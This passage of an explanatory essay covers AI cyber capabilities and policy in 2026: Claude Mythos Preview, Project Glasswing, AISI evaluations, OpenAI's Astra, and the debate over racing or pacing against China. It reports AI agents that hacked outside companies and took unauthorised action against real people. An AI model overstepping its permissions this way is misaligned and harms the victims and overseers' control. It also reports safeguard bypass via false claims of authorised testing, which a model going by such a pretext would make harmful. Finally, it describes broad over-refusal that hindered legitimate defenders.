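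Competition is another benefit. The House committee, which is very critical of Chinese models, found that American companies adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, which would address its worries about dependence on China. But an American open-weight model would be just as easy to strip of its safeguards, so people who object to open weights because of misuse want different policies from those who object because the weights are Chinese.

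Someone who downloads a model may not have the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a very good home graphics card holds. A criminal can rent suitable computers, but that costs money and leaves records. The smaller models that run on a laptop are less capable.

Defenders of open release mainly argue that one more open model adds little risk if criminals can already use GLM-5.2, stolen keys and free attack programs such as ARTEX. This is often a fair point about a single release, but it is less convincing as a general policy, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten releases raises the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent. Each increase is small, but together they raise the number by about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

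The risk added by a release also depends on what people can already download. A model that matches existing open models adds little, whereas the first open model to reach a dangerous capability could add a lot. The marginal risk is therefore probably highest when a developer releases the most capable open model yet. In biology, the laboratory trial of 2025 found that the closed models of that time gave novices no large benefit, which suggests that open models of similar ability pose a low marginal risk. We can't infer from that trial how much risk would come from open models that match the closed ones of 2026.

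### Adapting instead of restricting

Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that restrictions alone can't keep a capability away from bad actors for long if open models catch up within months. The first model to reach a capability is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. To stop everyone from matching it, governments would eventually have to watch ordinary computers as closely as they now watch nuclear material. She proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for anyone being able to have it. Defenders tried to use such a buffer after Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

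Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that restrictions would work, because every capable developer in the world would have to comply, and they fear that leaving AI in the hands of a few companies would create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the defences an attack has to get through. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see where the message came from and where its links lead. Such defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

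This argument is strongest for fraud and hacking, where defenders can filter messages and repair software, and where one failure is usually survivable. It is weaker for a new pathogen, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be repaired, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people before a vaccine is ready. Some defences, such as better ventilation and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, don't depend on knowing the pathogen, but they take years to put in place.

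Restriction and adaptation can also support each other, since slowing the spread of copies gives defenders more time. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. But starting work on defences early helps more than delaying copies. If a defence takes 18 months to build, work begins when the first closed model reaches a dangerous capability, and copies spread four months later, the public is exposed for 14 months. Doubling the delay cuts the exposure to ten months. Keeping the four-month delay but starting work a year earlier, when the capability is still a forecast, cuts it to two.

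## Claude Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that build or run important software, so that they could fix its flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

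### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had existed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

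Anthropic withheld the model because Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably stop people from using it for attacks. The company hurried to reach defenders because it expected rivals to catch up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards.

Eleven organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anybody can read and reuse. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water, health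 care and communications sectors.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Only a week later it launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with classifiers that block cyber work useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic seems to have made up for the classifiers' imprecision by blocking broadly. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, said the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 might also block some legitimate security work.

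### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Britain's AISI provides the best independent evidence of what Mythos Preview can do. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

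AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

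Project Glasswing participants have the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This helps explain why sources disagree about how far ahead Anthropic was. The Decoder's headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, was fair for the earlier version, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. But the newer version was clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 when Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

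Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model started inside the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it would succeed against good defences. Many small organisations probably have weakly defended networks.

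AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and expects it would do better with more. At the prices Anthropic set for participants once their free use ran out, 100 million tokens cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model reads and writes. A human expert might charge a similar amount for 20 hours of work, but an attacker can run many copies of a model at once and doesn't have to find an expert willing to commit a crime.

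### From discovery to installation

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which shows where delays occur in this process.

The model first reads a program's code and produces candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a flaw. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Because the definition is so broad, some will turn out to be harmless or wrong.

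Six outside security firms then try to reproduce the flaws and judge how serious they are. Of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, they confirmed 6,009 (94 per cent). They give priority to the flaws that look most serious, so the rate may differ for the rest. AI can speed up this step by producing a working attack, which is good evidence that a flaw is real, but the firms still have to check each one.

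Next, somebody has to report the flaw to the maintainers, the people who look after the program. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that the outside firms had checked, fewer than a third of the number of flaws those firms had confirmed. Other people had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says it has also lacked the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the outside check, sometimes because they asked for them, and some of these may be false alarms.

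The maintainers then have to write a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. Many are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably counts only finished patches. Mythos Preview can also write patches, and many participants use it for this, but someone who knows the program should still review them.

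Finally, the maintainers release a new version and everyone who uses the program has to install it. A hospital may need to test an update with its other software and find a time when it can switch the equipment off. AI can help with the testing, but it can't free up a scanner for the update while patients need it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had repaired two months earlier. A release also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Google has found a program on an attacker's server that wrote attacks from newly released repairs.

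Researchers usually publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. The deadline pressures software makers to act. But if a maintainer has hundreds of reports waiting, publishing on schedule can reveal unrepaired flaws to attackers.

The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from a copy of its count that Openwall (2026) posted. The later figures cover all Claude models.

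| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |

Between May and November, Anthropic and its partners reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired about 100. The number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At 100 a month, the maintainers would need nearly four years to repair those, even if Anthropic reported nothing else. The actual number of unrepaired flaws is probably somewhat lower, since some reports are mistaken and Anthropic does not hear about every repair.

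Companies that found flaws in their own code moved much faster. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that then ran on a weaker public model, repaired more than 2,100 in three weeks. These companies have paid staff, so they don't need to persuade a volunteer to make repairs. In the first month, about 50 participants found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic's May update doesn't include how many of these they repaired.

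### What a four-month lead is worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Suppose that important software contains 10,000 serious flaws, that defenders find all of them on the first day and repair 1,000 a month, and that attackers get an equally good model after four months. The number of flaws still open is then

10,000 − 4 × 1,000 = 6,000.

A better model for the defenders would not change this result, because they have already found everything. Either doubling the speed of repair or doubling the lead to eight months would cut the number to 2,000.

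Slow installation leaves more flaws open. If each of the 4,000 repairs has reached 60 per cent of computers by the time attackers catch up, the average computer running all this software still has 6,000 + 0.4 × 4,000 = 7,600 open flaws. But defenders can repair the most dangerous flaws first. If 1,000 of the flaws would let an attacker take over a machine remotely, and defenders can recognise them, they can repair them all in the first month. Judging severity well may therefore help defenders more than finding additional flaws.

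A four-month lead is close to what happened. One American developer's tests, which a House committee cited, suggest that a Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building attacks after about five months. AISI had warned in July that its estimates of open models' lag did not predict whether those models would repeat the recent jump.

### When more investment favours the defender

Better tools for both attackers and defenders can favour either side. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, modelled ground invasions and attacks through software flaws in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models, growing investment by both sides helps attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

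A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the two searches are independent. If the defender repairs everything it finds before the attacker strikes, the attacker can use

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

flaws. When both sides search badly, the attacker finds few flaws. When both search very well, the attacker finds almost all of them, but the defender has already repaired most.

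This depends on the defender repairing the flaws it finds. If it repairs only a share *f* of them, the attacker can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

In this model, better search eventually helps defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. Maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. That share may rise, but until it does, better AI search could leave many open-source programs less secure.

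Attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws. This helps defenders who make repairs quickly, since attackers will mostly find flaws that have already been fixed, but it doesn't help defenders with a long backlog of repairs.

There is some evidence that software becomes hard to attack after it has been heavily searched for flaws. The makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI tools on it before Mythos Preview. The new model found one real flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI reports that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools. The result is encouraging for defence, though disappointing for Anthropic's product.

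Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should deliberately speed up technologies that help defence more than attack. He thinks a world in which defence is easy is freer as well as safer, because people depend less on a powerful authority for protection. One example from software is rewriting old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistake, which helps defenders and is of almost no use to attackers.

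Mythos Preview doesn't fit Buterin's description well, because it can help attackers as well as defenders, so somebody has to decide who may use it. Anthropic has since moved closer to his idea. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the user only a defined result, such as a suggested repair, so the user cannot ask the model to write an attack. But a suggested repair still reveals where a flaw is. Anthropic intends its own scanning tool for code that customers own, but anyone can download an open-source program and might be able to submit it.

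### OpenAI's restricted release of Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. It rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level, which no earlier model had reached. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and build attacks that work on many well-defended systems, without human direction at every stage. AISI had not claimed this much for Mythos Preview, because the simulated networks in AISI's tests had no active defences.

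In April, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI decided to release Astra but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. This approach lets the public use the model for other work, but the developer depends on its safeguards from the day of release.

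Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for defenders, after watching how the first group used the model.

In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice, a user who keeps making such requests may lose their account, so detecting repeated attempts also matters.

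Refusals also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had been running into high refusal rates on leading models. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's published rules for trusted access allow users to test only systems they own or have permission to test, and forbid them to share or sell their access. Checking users' identities closes a gap that attackers have already used, since the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude it was doing authorised testing.

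### Small organisations and the choice of defenders

About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in June, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Giving the model first to the makers of widely used software was a sensible way to protect many people while few organisations had access. A town hospital without access still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, although leaving it out looks very unfair. For most of the June participants, Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

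The hospital still has to install the updates, replace equipment that no longer gets any, and correct mistakes in how it set up its network, none of which Microsoft can do for it. Extra staff might help it more than access to Mythos Preview would. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organisations concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find and use flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

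Wider access also creates more chances for theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting a criminal use its access. The expected number of leaks would be 0.02 a year with 200 organisations and 20 a year with 200,000. Attackers do look for such openings. One criminal group, for example, went after an unreleased Claude model. Tools that return only repairs would limit what a thief could do with stolen access.

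Another objection is that private companies are deciding who counts as a defender. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic declined to name the participants it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic may have good security reasons for secrecy, since a list of participants would help thieves, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the company favoured large customers or friendly governments.

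Governments are harder to classify as defenders. The US government protects hospitals and power grids, but its intelligence agencies also break into foreign networks, and when one agency reports a flaw for repair, another can no longer use it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how it would notice if a government used its access to carry out attacks.

Defenders who depend on a company also depend on the government that regulates it. The US export order of June 2026 covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, according to Cyber Security News. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better suited to run this kind of work. In October it opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals through three levels of access, which makes applying easier, but Anthropic still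 decides who gets access.

### Marketing and evidence

Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell attracts attention. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He complains that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic asked readers to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic's free credits also introduced its model to many large organisations that might later pay for it. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it has a similar commercial interest.

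Outside checks partly support the critics. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the project's public records in late summer. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. He also found that Anthropic's headline count listed 421 repairs but its detailed ledger only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could repeat his count. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

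Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of its description of each flaw before it releases the details, so outsiders can later confirm that it hasn't rewritten the description. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw was serious, or that another model would have missed it.

Epoch AI's review separates two claims that Anthropic made together. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at turning known flaws into working attacks, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. The size of its advantage at finding flaws is unclear. Serious flaws reported for 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but these organisations were also spending much more on looking for them. A startup called AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising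 a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only weak evidence that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

Schneier is therefore probably right that the public overestimates how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. The danger Anthropic described is still real, because it comes mainly from the model's skill at building attacks, and there is good evidence of that skill from outside the company. Epoch AI also thinks the model raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging which flaws matter, though Garrity's comparison suggests that its severity ratings are still much too high. Fewer false alarms would help defenders who have too few people to check reports.

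### Whether the defence creates the danger

Anthropic built Mythos Preview and then helped people defend against it, so critics can fairly ask whether the world would have been safer if nobody had built it. Anthropic did not design the model as a hacking tool, and attributes its cyber skills to general skill at programming and at working through long tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI has also come to see such skills as a by-product of general progress. A company that wants a better programming assistant may therefore unintentionally make a model that is better at hacking. To avoid this, it would have to give up some of the general improvement or find a way to remove the dangerous skills, and removing them would also take them away from defenders.

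AI can also be dangerous when nobody is misusing it. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

The best defence of Anthropic is that others were close behind. GPT-5.5 equalled the earlier version's score on the 32-step attack by May, so if Anthropic had held back, defenders would probably have faced a similar model soon, perhaps from a company that gave them no head start. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August, writing that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare", as ITPro reports. But every leading developer can reason this way, and if they all do, stronger models will keep arriving before maintainers have repaired the flaws the last ones found.

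## The race with China: staying ahead or slowing down

Governments often reason, as AI companies do, that if a rival will soon build the technology anyway, it may be safer to build it first. In Washington, that rival is nearly always China. This reasoning has shaped American policy on chips and safety rules, but in 2026 one of its best-known advocates, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, also began asking for a slower pace.

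### The case for racing

The main fear is that a hostile government could use AI to coerce other countries. Suppose it had AI that could break into almost any country's power grid, while its own systems were well protected. A credible threat might then be enough to win a dispute over territory or trade, without an attack. If the same AI also sped up research and did the work of millions of employees, other countries might never catch up.

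Advocates of racing add that a lead gives a developer time for safety. A developer whose nearest rival is two years behind can spend months testing a model before release, but one whose rival is two months behind could lose its lead by running the same tests. So people who worry about accidents should want the more careful side to be well ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made both arguments in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) could arrive by about the end of the decade, and that a lead of a year or two would be much safer than one of a month or two. He also complained that American labs were so badly secured that they might lose their lead to China. He later started a fund that invests in AI, so he has money at stake.

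In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI quickly, limit its rivals' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In a January 2026 essay summarised by Semafor, he asked democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

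In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead on some capabilities and not on others, and a slightly better model doesn't make up for a shortage of factories, energy or allies. Bauschard also asks why we should expect the United States to keep control of AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

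This is a good objection to treating every new Chinese model as a threat to American security. It is less persuasive for hacking, because a model can do damage without factories and a lead of a few months might be long enough for a serious attack. But an attacking government would still have to expect retaliation by ordinary means, so a short lead in hacking would probably be worth less than the racing argument assumes.

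### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of safety in such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

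A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider two equally capable teams that know they are equal. If both choose safety *s*, each wins half the time, and each can expect

*s* × (½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − *e*)) = *s*(1 − *e*/2).

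A team that cuts its safety very slightly wins every time and has an expected payoff of almost *s*. With *s* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, matching the rival is worth 0.81 and undercutting it is worth almost 0.9. The rival then has the same reason to cut a little further. If there is any enmity, neither team has a reason to stop until safety reaches zero and the winner is certain to cause a disaster, which leaves both worse off than if they had stayed at 0.9.

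Things go better if one team is ahead. Suppose that the leader's capability exceeds the other team's by Δ and that the leader chooses safety *s*. To win, the laggard has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard stays out as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. Doubling the lead makes the leader completely safe, while doubling the enmity instead cuts its safety to 0.25.

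This supports the argument that a longer lead is safer, but it also shows how a country could lose the safety benefit of extending its lead. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the enmity in the derivation above is the laggard's, since the laggard decides whether to cut corners. If the United States increased its lead by 50%, and this made China 50% more hostile to an American victory, the leader's safety would not change.

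The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Maximum capability and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
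|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little, on average, from a small cut in safety, but one that knows its rival is barely ahead can see that a small cut would put it in front. Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster too. With *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no information, the risk is 80 per cent with five teams, compared with 50 per cent with two.

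### What the model leaves out

In the real race, developers release new models every few months, and a company that falls behind can catch up with its next one. Rivals can therefore respond to one another's behaviour, for instance by pausing when another pauses, which would be impossible in a race that happened only once.

Safety work doesn't always slow development. Some of it improves the product, because customers prefer an AI system that follows their instructions. Capabilities aren't fixed in advance either, because a laggard can learn from the leader. The race model also leaves out misuse. A team that comes second, or one whose AI system is stolen, can still do harm.

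The model's most important assumption is probably that both teams agree about the danger. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will skimp on safety even if it has no enmity towards its rival. Evidence that AI is dangerous can make governments more careful. If both come to fear a disaster much more than losing, they care less about who wins. In the model, this has the same effect as a fall in enmity.

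A more recent model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute also includes how much two rivals fear losing control of AI. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes the model's four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the column, the laggard in the model stops sprinting once it sees catastrophe as bad enough, and cutting off its chips does not have the same effect. In practice, chips could still matter, because a laggard without enough of them can't sprint even if it wants to.

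In the real race too, mutual fear and a small gap both push developers to cut corners, and a policy can reduce one of these pressures while adding to the other. But we can't use any of this to estimate how likely a disaster is in that race.

### The pacing dispute of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

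A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Advocates of slowing down cite the breach as an example of the harm caused by moving too fast, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it forced the company to pause its training.

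OpenAI, as a company, supported the statement's aim. In a response quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it. thezvi argues that companies and governments must prepare before a slowdown is urgent, because by then it will be too late to work out how to coordinate one.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

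Amodei's plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it follows its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and going as far as a full pause. Amodei still believes that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. He therefore also wants tighter controls on chips, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation, so that China does not overtake the United States while American companies slow down.

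The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, but President Trump did not. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to a column in The New Indian Express. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the column cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

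Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, has a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Because it is ahead, Anthropic would gain if every company had to keep to the same speed.

Anthropic has a stake in the plan, but this matters more for some steps than for others. Evaluators inside a company can embarrass it, and the leading company has at least as much to fear from them as its rivals do. A limit on progress is more open to abuse, because rival companies would be agreeing not to improve their products too quickly, which competition law normally forbids. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. His November follow-up, *We Must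 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

Chinese state media also objected. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In alleging exclusion, Global Times overlooks Amodei's third step, which is to negotiate with China. But he does want to keep China behind in the meantime, so Chinese officials have reason to doubt that a slowdown on his terms would benefit them.

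### How much time a lead buys

A New Indian Express columnist sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims seem compatible, at least in principle. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. The leader could stop for six months, work at half speed for a year or work at three-quarters speed for two years. In each case, the leader gives up six months of progress and the rival draws level at the end of the period.

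A six-month lead allows at most six months of delay, however the leader spreads it out. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models by roughly four to seven months, which is much less than Amodei's "extra year or two". For American companies to delay that long and stay ahead, China would have to slow down as well, whether by agreement or for lack of chips. If chip controls permanently cut China's speed to three-quarters of normal, American companies could also work at three-quarters speed without losing any of their lead.

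The calculation changes if China learns from American companies. Suppose half of China's progress came from copying American models. If American companies slowed down, China would slow down too, so a six-month lead would allow twelve months of delay. China would also get half of any extra speed that American companies gained by racing. Nobody knows the true share, but the more China depends on copying, the less the United States gains from racing and the less it loses from slowing down.

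The argument for staying ahead assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. Companies have given up time for safety in a few small cases. OpenAI paused training in the summer, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could use it first. But Anthropic kept building stronger models and launched a successor two months later, so withholding the model reduced its sales more than it slowed its progress.

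The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did not slow down when the danger that had justified the race was gone. Many physicists had joined because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence indicated that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. The others had reasons to continue, including the war with Japan.

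American officials describe the lead over China as something to keep. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the lead itself is the defence, slowing down would look like weakening it. The promise that a lead will allow time for safety work is therefore unreliable unless whoever is ahead decides in advance when to slow down and for how long.

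### Chip controls

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to keep its lead. Training and running strong models take large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy, and that buying it required a licence.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to prevent this. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

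The controls delay China's access to each generation of chips but don't block it permanently. Trump suggested that month that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. This might preserve the steady gap that the leader would need in order to slow down safely.

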